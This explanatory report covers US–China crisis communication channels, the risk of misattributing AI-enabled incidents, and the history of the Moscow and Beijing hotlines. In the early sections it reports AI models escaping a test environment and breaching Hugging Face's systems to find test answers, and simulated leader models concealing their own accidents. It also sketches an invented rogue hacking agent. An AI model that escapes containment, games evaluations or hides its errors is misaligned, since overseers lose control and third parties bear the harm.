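# US–China crisis communication channels and the misattribution of AI-enabled incidents

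## How an incident can be mistaken for an attack by a state

The United States and China have several hotlines for urgent messages between their governments or militaries. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) dates the first, a secure telephone link between the two presidents, to April 1998. The Defense Telephone Link between the two defence establishments followed in 2008. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to add a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But China has often left American calls unanswered in a crisis, and it suspended military contacts in 2022.

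An AI-enabled incident is one in which an AI system carries out a harmful act, helps someone carry one out, or causes harm by producing a false report. The US or Chinese government could mistake such an incident for a deliberate attack by the other and strike back. The other government would see that strike as unprovoked and have reason to retaliate.

Four institutions matter most. The Pentagon is the headquarters of the US Department of Defense, whose officials operate the US side of the military lines. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces and takes orders from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body. The White House is the office of the US president, who decides whether to respond to an attack with force. China's foreign ministry handles its diplomacy, and the US ambassador telephoned the ministry after two military aircraft collided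 in 2001.

### The chain from incident to response

Between the first failure and a military reply lie several steps, and the process can stop at any of them.

1. Something breaks. A port's control system shuts down, a drone hits a ship, or a report places weapons aboard a vessel that carries none.
2. Somebody notices. This may be a private company, which sees the damage long before it knows the cause.
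3. Analysts decide who did it and whether they meant it.
4. Leaders ask the other side what happened, or they do not.
5. An answer comes, or it does not.
6. Leaders act. They may do nothing, protest, impose sanctions, disable a network or use weapons.

A shorter version comes from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a crisis involving military AI into initiation, action, effect and response, and lists seven ways one can begin. Three are technical failures: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, an error that they cannot, and a signal distorted by natural causes. The other four are uses of the system by a government, which may disrupt or destroy something, either on purpose or through an accident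 or an unauthorised act. Only two of the seven are deliberate attacks. A foreign government sees only what the drone or the software did and has to infer the cause, which it does in the third, fourth and fifth steps above.

Sisson's model concerns military systems, so it leaves out criminals and private laboratories. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, proposed in a comment on her paper that risks also be sorted by whether they come from a government, somebody outside government, or a flaw in the technology.

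In July 2026, NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* described a scenario in which somebody with no tie to any state uses an AI hacking agent to take down part of the American power grid. Commentators hostile to China blame Beijing on circumstantial evidence, a rash president blacks out Chinese cities in return, and the conflict escalates to missiles. The essay did not call this likely within a year or two, only likely enough to be worth preventing. Shashank Joshi, Washington bureau chief of *The Economist*, replied that Americans were unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack and that states have generally kept their retaliation limited. An unnamed figure in AI policy added that officials would not jump to a conclusion. The essay responded that both critics assumed the president would have honest, capable intelligence staff and the patience to listen to them. The disagreement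 was about the judgement of analysts and leaders, and neither critic, in the replies quoted, denied that an AI agent could cause the blackout.

### Wrong author and wrong intent

Attribution means working out who carried out an act, who ordered it and whether they meant it. Misattribution means either blaming the wrong party, such as blaming Beijing for the work of a criminal gang, or identifying the right party but misjudging its intent, such as mistaking a malfunction for an ordered attack.

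The distinction matters because it determines what the accused government has to do. If it had no part in the incident, it needs to show that somebody else was responsible, or at least that its own forces were not. But if its drone killed foreign sailors by accident, it has to admit the killing before it can explain it, and most governments are reluctant to do that.

A third party can cause an error about who was responsible through a false flag operation, in which it disguises its act as somebody else's. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI-made disinformation could help hide the perpetrator. Errors about intent can occur without deception, and Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) described how they arise in computer networks. Most cyberattacks require the attacker to break into the target's network beforehand and prepare. Spies who only want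 to read documents also break in, and the network's owner often cannot tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. In a crisis, a government that finds intruders in its systems may fear an imminent attack and decide to strike first. This is called inadvertent escalation, because one side did something whose effect on the other it did not foresee or intend.

AI models can make the same mistake about intent. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of 21 simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders of two rival states. In 18 of the games, the simulation at least once made a player's move more violent than the player had chosen, to simulate an accident. The models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression and did not disclose their own, although the prompts invited them to. These games are weak evidence about how presidents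 behave. They bear more directly on the advice presidents may get, since AI models are increasingly present in militaries and foreign ministries, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*.

### Four kinds of incident

**A cyberattack** can lead to both errors. The attacker can route it through other people's computers, so the victim may blame the wrong party. Even if the victim identifies the attacker, the problem that Buchanan and Cunningham described remains. AI also increases the number of attacks that analysts have to investigate. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) includes the case of a Chinese-linked group that used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. A state was behind that intrusion. Analysts who learn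 from such cases to suspect Beijing will usually have good grounds, but they will also be more likely to blame it for an attack it did not carry out.

**An accident with an autonomous weapon**, one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision each time, mostly leads to the error about intent. Wreckage and radar tracks tend to show whose weapon it was, but not whether an officer gave the order or the software mistook a fishing boat for a warship. Colin Kahl, an American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, pointed out in his comment on Sisson's paper that outsiders can hardly tell a drone with AI software from one without it. A government that blames the software is therefore asking its rival to believe something the rival cannot see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the AI policy researcher Chris Meserole's view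 that such an accident would be exceedingly hard to de-escalate once the other side had read it as aggression.

**A false report written by AI** can lead a government to blame its rival for something that never happened. The report may invent an attack or misrepresent the intent behind a real event. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September 2026 an error of the second kind. That spring, the American military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an analyst's AI chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the report and says that aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. This gives some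 support to Joshi's trust in careful officials, although they checked very late. Because the mistake was American, China had done nothing that it could have explained or apologised for.

**A rogue AI action** is harm done by an AI system acting outside what its developer or user intended, with no state directing it. Observers can make both errors at once, blaming a state that did not act and assuming an intent that no person had. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test environment and gone looking for the answers to their test. Both companies were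 American and the damage was limited. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, said that people would have called the same break-in cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese.

### What a channel can do

Leaders can first use a communication channel at the fourth step, when they decide whether to ask the other government about the incident. A reply can return the process to the third step, because it gives analysts new information to weigh.

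A crisis channel can give leaders more time to decide. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that in earlier crisis management, one of the conditions was that leaders had hours to decide, not seconds. Waiting for a reply gives a president a reason to hold off that advisers and the public can understand. Even a confirmation of receipt helps. Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only line on which a junior officer could confirm that a message had arrived without having to answer it. Beijing would not have to commit to anything, and Washington would know that someone there had received its question.

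A channel can also carry a denial or an admission. In the autumn of 2020 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not going to manufacture a crisis with China before the election. That call succeeded, but a guilty government can send a denial as easily as an innocent one.

For this reason the third use, carrying evidence, may matter most with AI. One side can send server logs, a drone's flight data or the time at which engineers switched a system off, and the other can compare them with its own records. Sun Chenghao wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a genuine malfunction from a hostile act. This is difficult. OpenAI and Hugging Face were cooperating and had every reason to agree, but their first accounts still described materially different routes into Hugging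 Face's systems. Two rival militaries would start with less goodwill and more to hide. They would also have to be sure that they were talking to each other, which is why Kahl suggests agreed procedures for verifying voices and texts, so that nobody can use AI-made fakes to impersonate either side.

### One incident, followed twice

In this invented case, a software company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent that searches for weaknesses in industrial control systems. The agent gets out of its test network and, still working on its task, breaks into the computers of a fuel terminal on Guam, where the United States has large naval and air bases. The terminal's pumps stop in the same week that the PLA is holding an exercise near Taiwan.

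The terminal's operator notices within minutes and alerts the navy. By morning American analysts have correctly traced the intrusion to servers in Hangzhou. They also recognise a technique that a group linked to the PLA has used before. They infer that the PLA has cut off the fuel to slow an American response over Taiwan, and they report this to the White House with moderate confidence.

Suppose first that the channel works. A Pentagon official calls over the Defense Telephone Link, reads out the time of the break-in and the addresses of the servers, and asks whether the PLA is responsible. The officer in Beijing confirms the details and promises an answer. The president decides to wait a day. Police in Hangzhou reach the company that afternoon, and its engineers find the agent and shut it down. Fourteen hours after the first call, Beijing replies that no state body ordered the intrusion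 and sends the agent's logs. American analysts compare them with the terminal's records. The times match, and the attempts to get back into the terminal stopped in the minute the company says it cut the power. Some analysts still suspect a cover story, and no one can prove them wrong. But the pumps are running again and nothing further has happened, so the White House demands compensation and sets the military options aside.

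Suppose that nobody in Beijing picks up. The officers on duty may have an innocent reason. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese officials avoid talking to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Officials in Washington take the silence as a sign of guilt. Meanwhile the agent keeps running, because nobody in China knows to look for it, and on Wednesday it stops the pumps at a second terminal, in Japan. The analysts record a second wave and raise their confidence from moderate to high. On Thursday the president orders a cyber operation against the network the PLA is using for its exercise.

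PLA commanders, who have never heard of the fuel terminal on Guam, lose contact with their ships off Taiwan. Their own analysts investigate who caused it and whether it was intentional. They correctly conclude that the United States has deliberately attacked China's forces.

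## What a hotline does: the Washington–Moscow links

American ideas about what a hotline can do come largely from the Moscow link, which the two governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During that crisis, officials in Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word settlement offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history of the link, recounts that a second, tougher message arrived before the White House had finished answering the first, and both leaders ended up communicating through the news media.

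The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct line in 1958, but American officers and diplomats reportedly disliked the idea of a president dealing with the Russians without their knowledge. The Cuban Missile Crisis made the proposal urgent. The American and Soviet governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August.

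### Building a line for text

The governments chose teleprinters, which send typed text over a wire and print it at the other end, rather than the red telephone shown in films. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that a telephone seemed more likely to increase the risk of war. A leader might decide in haste, lose his temper or phrase something badly, and an interpreter might mistranslate. Text gave both sides time to think. Strong enough voice encryption also barely existed in 1963.

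The short memorandum commits each government to keep its end of the link working and to ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of any message it receives. It does not commit either government to answer, and it does not list the situations that would justify a message, beyond "time of emergency". American negotiators had argued in December 1962 that such a list was neither necessary nor desirable.

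The main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up, so the backup was a sensible precaution.

To keep messages secret, a machine combined each character with a random one from a punched tape. The receiving machine reversed the operation with an identical tape, and the operators destroyed both copies. This cipher is unbreakable if the tape is truly random and never reused. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which gave them to the host government. Both sides used a commercial Norwegian machine, which cost about $1,000, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods.

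Washington writes its messages in English and Moscow writes in Russian. The receiving side translates them so that its own linguists can judge the nuances. At the Pentagon, six two-man teams worked eight-hour shifts under officers titled Presidential Translator. The translator on duty reads an incoming message first and decides whether the president needs an oral version at once. Washington sends a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour. The operators pick apolitical texts, usually poems, short stories or pieces about nature and music. Satellites replaced the cable in 1978, fax machines replaced the teleprinters in 1988, and email followed in 2008. Presidents speak on a separate voice line, generally by appointment.

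### The war of June 1967

According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the first substantive message reached Washington at 7.59 a.m. on 5 June 1967. Israel had attacked Egypt a few hours earlier, starting the Six-Day War. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and Moscow held Washington responsible for restraining Israel. By 10 June the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson had exchanged twenty messages.

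Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered that the hotline ended at the Pentagon and ordered an extension to the White House. American operators asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address the premier and, following their answer, addressed Johnson's first message to "Comrade Kosygin". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later told Llewellyn Thompson, then the American ambassador in Moscow, that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

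On the second day the line helped to correct a case of misattribution. Egypt had accused American aircraft of taking part in the Israeli attack, and the Soviet press had repeated the charge. Johnson protested over the hotline and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are." Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, whose crews had seen no American aircraft in the fighting, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. American diplomats had made the same complaint earlier with little effect. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the crews had reported, so American officials went on rebutting a charge that Moscow no longer believed. Johnson wrote on 7 June that the story had already brought mobs to American embassies and led seven Arab countries to break off relations.

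The speed of the line also caused trouble, because the two leaders could reach each other in minutes but Moscow could not keep its own ambassador to the United Nations up to date. On the morning of 6 June, Johnson proposed that both governments back a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer, and in the meantime the Soviet ambassador accepted a ceasefire without any withdrawal. Thompson thought Washington would probably have agreed to include the withdrawal, which Moscow preferred.

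On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. The US Navy sent aircraft to the scene. Soviet observers could have thought that American warplanes flying towards the battle meant the United States was entering the war, so Johnson told Kosygin where they were going and why. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson considered this a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians.

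Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria within hours. According to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Moscow transmitted the message at 8.48 a.m., the Pentagon had it at 8.52, and Johnson received a translation at 9.05. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military".

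McNamara then suggested turning the Sixth Fleet, the American fleet in the Mediterranean, towards the east. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, pointed out that Soviet submarines would notice the turn and tell Moscow immediately. Johnson ordered the turn as a warning, but his written reply, which left at 9.39, was calm and contained no threat.

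The two sides exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. According to Thompson, the tension eased when television pictures from the Security Council showed that Israel considered the ceasefire in effect. Simon and Simon credit the outcome mostly to level-headed Americans and conclude that a hotline is a poor channel for negotiating. The hotline kept Johnson and Kosygin talking until the fighting died down, but it had also carried the ultimatum.

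### The war of October 1973

The hotline served less well six years later, after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. When the Security Council called a ceasefire on 22 October, Israeli troops kept advancing and began to encircle an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. Brezhnev protested over the hotline the next day in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). The message arrived at 12.36 p.m. and Richard Nixon answered at 1.10. He said he understood that the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire and promised to insist that Israel respect it. The reply was quick but hardly candid. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, indicate that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had all but approved the Israeli violations.

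Neither side used the hotline for the most dangerous exchange of the 1973 war. On the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev sent Nixon a letter through Dobrynin, proposing that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together and warning that he might otherwise have to act alone (*Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). Before midnight, American officials had raised the alert level of US forces around the world, including nuclear forces. The State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* shows that Nixon's answer went to the Soviet embassy at 5.40 the next morning. In *Brezhnev and Nixon* (2018), the historian Sergei Radchenko uses newly declassified documents to argue that the near-clash resulted from bad crisis management rather than, as an older theory held, a Soviet bid to undercut American influence.

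The leaders used the hotline again on the night of 26 October. Brezhnev wanted supplies for the encircled Egyptians. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to raise food, medicine and blood with Israel urgently and to try to get an answer by late afternoon. Israel let a convoy through within days because of American pressure. The hotline's role was to carry Nixon's written commitment, with its target time, to Brezhnev.

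### Agreements on what to report

In both wars, the leaders decided whether to send a message as events happened. For accidents, Washington and Moscow tried to decide this beforehand. *Hotline*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how negotiators in the arms-limitation talks set up one working group on accidents and another on improving the link. Both groups produced agreements in September 1971.

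Under the accidents agreement, each side must notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also notify the other when its warning systems detect unidentified objects or when something appears to be interfering with those systems. Each must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The two sides are to rely primarily on the hotline for urgent messages.

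This wording is useful because it does not require a government to know the cause before it gives notice. It also covers acts that nobody in authority ordered. But each government judges for itself whether an event could lead to nuclear war, and it has a reason to decide that the event could not, since giving notice may reveal an embarrassing fault. The United States did not use the hotline on 9 November 1979, when a false alarm at the American air-defence command appeared to show a full Soviet missile attack.

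The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with much smaller events. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and crowding each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement requires ships watching one another to stay well clear and forbids them to simulate attacks by "aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes" or other weapons at passing ships. After a collision, each navy sends information through the other's naval attaché. The two navies also agreed to review the rules "annually, or more frequently as the Parties may decide". At these meetings, officers could go through incidents with charts and photographs, without asking presidents or foreign ministers to intervene.

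In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department in Washington and one in the defence ministry in Moscow. These permanently staffed offices at first exchanged official notices of missile launches, and soon also handled the much larger volume of notices that arms-control treaties generated. Either side may also send other messages "as a display of good will", and the staffs are to meet at least once a year. A 1988 agreement also required at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending those launch notices.

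Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to computer networks in June 2013. The two countries' cyber emergency teams were to exchange technical information about malicious software, and a new voice line connected senior cyber officials in the White House and the Kremlin. The presidents also assigned the risk reduction centres "to make formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern". This allowed Washington to ask about an intrusion before accusing anyone, as a wrongly suspected government would want.

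However, Washington's best-known use of the arrangement was to make an accusation. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, the Obama administration sent a warning through the centres about Russian interference. Moscow received the message but continued to deny interfering, and WikiLeaks continued to publish emails that Russian military hackers had stolen from the Democratic campaign. The Kremlin had little reason to answer honestly, and American officials had little to learn from an answer because they already believed they knew who was responsible.

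### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks before through diplomatic channels, but the Russian officers at the early-warning radar had not received the notice. They saw a large rocket climbing from an area where American submarines might fire, and passed on an alarm.

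The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes Russian officers could see that the rocket was flying away from their country, and it came down near Spitsbergen. Some specialists regard the incident as the nearest Russia has come to a mistaken launch, while others think the warning system worked as it should and Yeltsin was never likely to fire.

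The failure occurred inside the Russian government, where the notice did not get from the officials who had it to the crew who needed it, so a faster line from Oslo would not have helped. In 2000 Washington and Moscow agreed to open a joint centre where officers from both countries would look at the same launch data. This would have removed the need to pass such notices along, but the centre never opened.

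### What a line needs

The Soviet and Russian cases suggest that the first priority is to agree on which events require a message. The hotline carried nothing about the Middle East between 12 May and 4 June 1967, while Egypt expelled UN troops and closed a strait that Israel had said it would fight over. A duty to notify the other side of particular events leaves less of the decision to leaders who hope a problem will go away. These must be events that a duty officer can recognise, such as a launch or a collision, because "a risk of nuclear war" leaves too much to argue about.

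A line also needs permanent staff who know the other side's language and equipment, and it needs regular traffic. Operators send poems every hour to test the machines, and staff get practice from handling launch notices and annual reviews. Not all of this traffic should go over the leaders' line. Jimmy Carter once used it to send Brezhnev a personal message, which the Soviets considered improper. The risk reduction centres can handle daily business without making anyone wonder whether a crisis has begun.

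A hotline also needs someone with the authority to answer. During the Six-Day War in 1967, the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. When a real message arrives at the Pentagon, the staff lock the doors and come under the president's direct orders. In Moscow, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, was in session throughout the war and probably approved most of Kosygin's messages. On the night of 5 June it agreed on what he would say, but about ten hours passed before anyone sent the message. An answer must also reach the ambassadors, commanders and radar crews whose next move depends on it.

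It is much harder to establish how much danger such lines have averted. Freeman and McFarland recall that Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, called the hotline "invaluable in major crises", and the official American history attached to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* states that it has proved its worth. Both judgements come from a government that ran the line. Simon and Simon know of eleven Cold War episodes in which one side or the other used it, but when they wrote, only the 1967 messages were readily accessible to scholars, and those only partly support Johnson's claim that the line had eased matters.

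The cases are also a biased sample, because leaders tend to write to each other when they already want to avoid a war. A peaceful ending is therefore weak evidence that the hotline helped. The false alarm of 1979 and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that alarmed the Soviet leadership, both ended safely without it. There is good evidence that the hotline cleared up particular misunderstandings in 1967, above all about American aircraft, but the available documents do not show that it prevented a war in any crisis.

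## The lines between Washington and Beijing and their record to 2021

The United States and China had no hotline during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles near the island and Washington sent two naval battle groups. Kan (2014) recounts in *U.S.-China Military Contacts* that a Chinese naval officer later asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, the American commander in the Pacific, what he had been thinking at the time. Prueher answered, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number."

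Between 1998 and 2020 the two governments made seven arrangements for talking about military and security problems. Freeman and McFarland cover most of these arrangements. Three are hotlines: the presidential link, the Defense Telephone Link and the cyber hotline. The other four provide for meetings, notices or rules of behaviour.

| Arrangement | Who is at either end | What it carries | How contact is made |
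|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential link (1998) | The two presidents | Secure voice calls on any subject | One side asks for a call and the other president accepts or does not |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | Naval and air officers | Discussion of safety at sea and in the air | Scheduled meetings, with no procedure for a crisis |
| Defense Telephone Link (2008) | Defence ministers and senior officers | Secure voice calls, and video since 2015 | A written proposal, normally 48 hours ahead; no notice needed in a crisis |
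| Memorandum on major military activities (2014) | The two defence ministries | News of policy and strategy, and observation of exercises | Voluntary notices, with a yearly review |
| Memorandum on air and sea encounters (2014) | Crews that meet at sea or in the air | Rules of behaviour, at first only for surface warships | Crews apply the rules on the spot |
| Cyber hotline (2016) | Officials who handle cybercrime | Cybercrime and related issues | One side raises a request for help that has run into difficulty |
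| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group (2020) | Defence officials | Discussion of how the two forces would talk in a crisis | Scheduled meetings |

### How the arrangements work

Bill Clinton announced the presidential link in October 1997, during President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington. He said it would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice", in remarks published by the USC US-China Institute. The foreign ministers signed the agreement the following spring, and the presidents first used the line on 25 May 1998, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* (1998) reported that they talked for 40 minutes about South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons.

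The maritime agreement of January 1998 set up meetings that were supposed to help prevent accidents. Kan describes it as an agreement to hold meetings, without rules for encounters or any provision for communicating in a crisis. The Soviet–American agreement of 1972, by contrast, had set rules for what captains could and could not do. The two militaries needed eight years of talks to hold their first joint exercise under the maritime agreement, a search and rescue drill in 2006, and they held no meetings the next year. In October 2010, American officers complained about several dangerous encounters. The Chinese side replied that American operations near China created the risk, so another collision could not be an accident and could only be the United States' fault.

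American officials first raised the idea of a defence hotline in 2003 and got no encouraging answer until 2007. *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* (Patterson, 2008) reports that the talks gained momentum that September, when George W. Bush raised the matter with President Hu Jintao. David Sedney of the Pentagon and Major General Qian Lihua signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, according to Minnick (2009). *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) records that Defense Secretary Robert Gates tested the line in April by congratulating his counterpart, Liang Guanglie, on his recent promotion.

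An American admiral and a Chinese general first put the line to practical use a month later, when they discussed two transport aircraft bringing earthquake relief supplies to Sichuan. But when Chinese ships harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in March 2009, Gates did not use the line. Kan writes that the PLA did not agree to "actually use" it until May 2011, although her account includes the earthquake call. By 2013 ministers and chiefs of staff were using it for routine conversations.

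An annex for crises, added with the video extension, sets out the procedure for calls. In the text published by the USC US-China Institute, the side that wants a call sends a written proposal with the caller's name, the person sought, the reason, and a preferred and an alternative time. The other side should answer yes or no in writing within 24 hours. In a crisis, the first side can ask without notice, and if the person it wants is unavailable, either side may propose someone else, including someone of lower rank. If the secure line fails, the two sides should consider using an ordinary one.

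The annex sets no shorter deadline for replying in a crisis, and the mechanism is voluntary, so a government that declines a call after 23 hours has followed the procedure. The Moscow link delivers a written message whether or not the recipient wants to talk. On the Defense Telephone Link, by contrast, the recipient must agree to talk before the caller can say anything beyond the reason given in the proposal.

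The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) announced the two memoranda during Barack Obama's visit to Beijing in November 2014, though Freeman and McFarland date them to May. Neither memorandum is binding. Washington wanted to add rules for encounters between aircraft and advance notice of ballistic missile launches, which it had exchanged with Moscow since 1988.

The cyber hotline followed a September 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. It grew out of law-enforcement cooperation, so it was mainly for criminal cases rather than suspected attacks by a state. The 2020 working group came at the end of a year in which the two countries had quarrelled over Covid-19, Washington had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston, and Beijing had expelled American journalists.

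### Belgrade, 1999

The presidential link was a year old at the time of its first crisis. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo, and on the night of 7 May 1999 American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. Crowds besieged the American embassy in Beijing the next day and trapped the ambassador, James Sasser, inside.

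Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake and to ask for help restraining the crowds. The Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) reported that the hotline went unused because Beijing did not respond to American suggestions for a call. White House spokesman Joe Lockhart told reporters that Clinton had offered to talk whenever Jiang was ready and that the next move was Jiang's. Jiang did speak to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, on 10 May over the Moscow–Beijing line.

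The silence had precedents. Deng Xiaoping did not take a call from President George H. W. Bush after the Tiananmen Square killings in June 1989. In 1969, during border fighting between China and the Soviet Union, Aleksei Kosygin tried to reach Mao Zedong by hotline. The Chinese operator told him, "You are a revisionist, therefore I will not connect you."

Jiang and Clinton spoke on 14 May, a week after the bombing. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), Clinton expressed regret and promised an investigation. He had already expressed regret by calling the bombing a tragic mistake in public on 8 May and writing to Jiang on 9 May, as another ministry account confirms. The unanswered call therefore delayed a conversation, and perhaps some help for Sasser, but it did not keep the American explanation from reaching Beijing.

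Many Chinese people did not believe the explanation, and Chinese newspapers and officials insisted that the attack was deliberate. American investigators concluded that the aircraft had been given the wrong coordinates, which China disputed, according to *Shared Victimhood*, a study of how the *People's Daily* reported the bombing. The intended target was a Yugoslav military supply office on the same street. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the strike was the only one of the campaign his agency had organised, according to the encyclopaedia article *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*. Since the CIA did not normally choose bombing targets, an American could see its role as the reason for the mistake, while a suspicious Chinese reader could see it as evidence of a plot.

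American bombs' reputation for accuracy made it harder for people to accept that one had hit an embassy by accident. In October 1999, *The Observer* in London and *Politiken* in Copenhagen quoted unnamed sources who said that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. Washington and Beijing signed a compensation agreement that December. In the spring of 2000, Jiang himself telephoned Clinton to thank him for his work on a trade bill, a gesture that Glaser (2000) called unprecedented.

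### Hainan, 2001

At 9.07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a Chinese naval fighter collided with an American EP-3, a plane that collects electronic intelligence, about 70 miles off Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The EP-3's pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control after a long fall and landed at a Chinese naval airfield on Hainan 26 minutes after the collision. The PLA held the 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

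Prueher, who had once wished for a telephone number, was now the ambassador in Beijing. He rang the foreign ministry that morning and could not get through. Accounts of how long he waited differ:

- Darryl Johnson, a senior State Department official, says in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the ministry received Prueher at 7 p.m., "almost 12 hours" after the event. By the clock it was just under ten.
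- Prueher himself remembers an urgent summons at about nine in the evening, in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026), an oral history of the crisis. That fits the usual figure of twelve hours.
- Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, speaks of three days without a response in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* (2026). He may be counting the time until the Chinese side was ready to negotiate.
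- Tang Jiaxuan, then China's foreign minister, writes that his colleague Zhou Wenzhong hurried to meet Prueher that same day (Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*).

While Prueher waited, the American military published its own statement at 3 p.m. Beijing time. Chinese officials resented this and told the Americans that they should have handled the matter privately at a much higher level. But Dennis Wilder, who led the CIA's analysts on China, says that the foreign minister, the defence minister and Jiang all refused to take calls. Tang was in France and did not land in Beijing until 3 April.

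Officials in Beijing also had little reliable information to pass on. Johnson heard later that most of the leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day, and the foreign ministry apparently had no office staffed around the clock. Admiral Dennis Blair, Prueher's successor as commander in the Pacific, learned at a seminar years later that five reports had gone from Hainan to Beijing and no two agreed. The navy, the army, the governor and the senior party official had each sent one. The foreign ministry also could not speak for the PLA. It promised American diplomats access to the crew, but the officers on Hainan kept the diplomats waiting until late on 3 April. By then Prueher had publicly complained that China had held the crew incommunicado for over 32 hours (Taipei Times, 2001).

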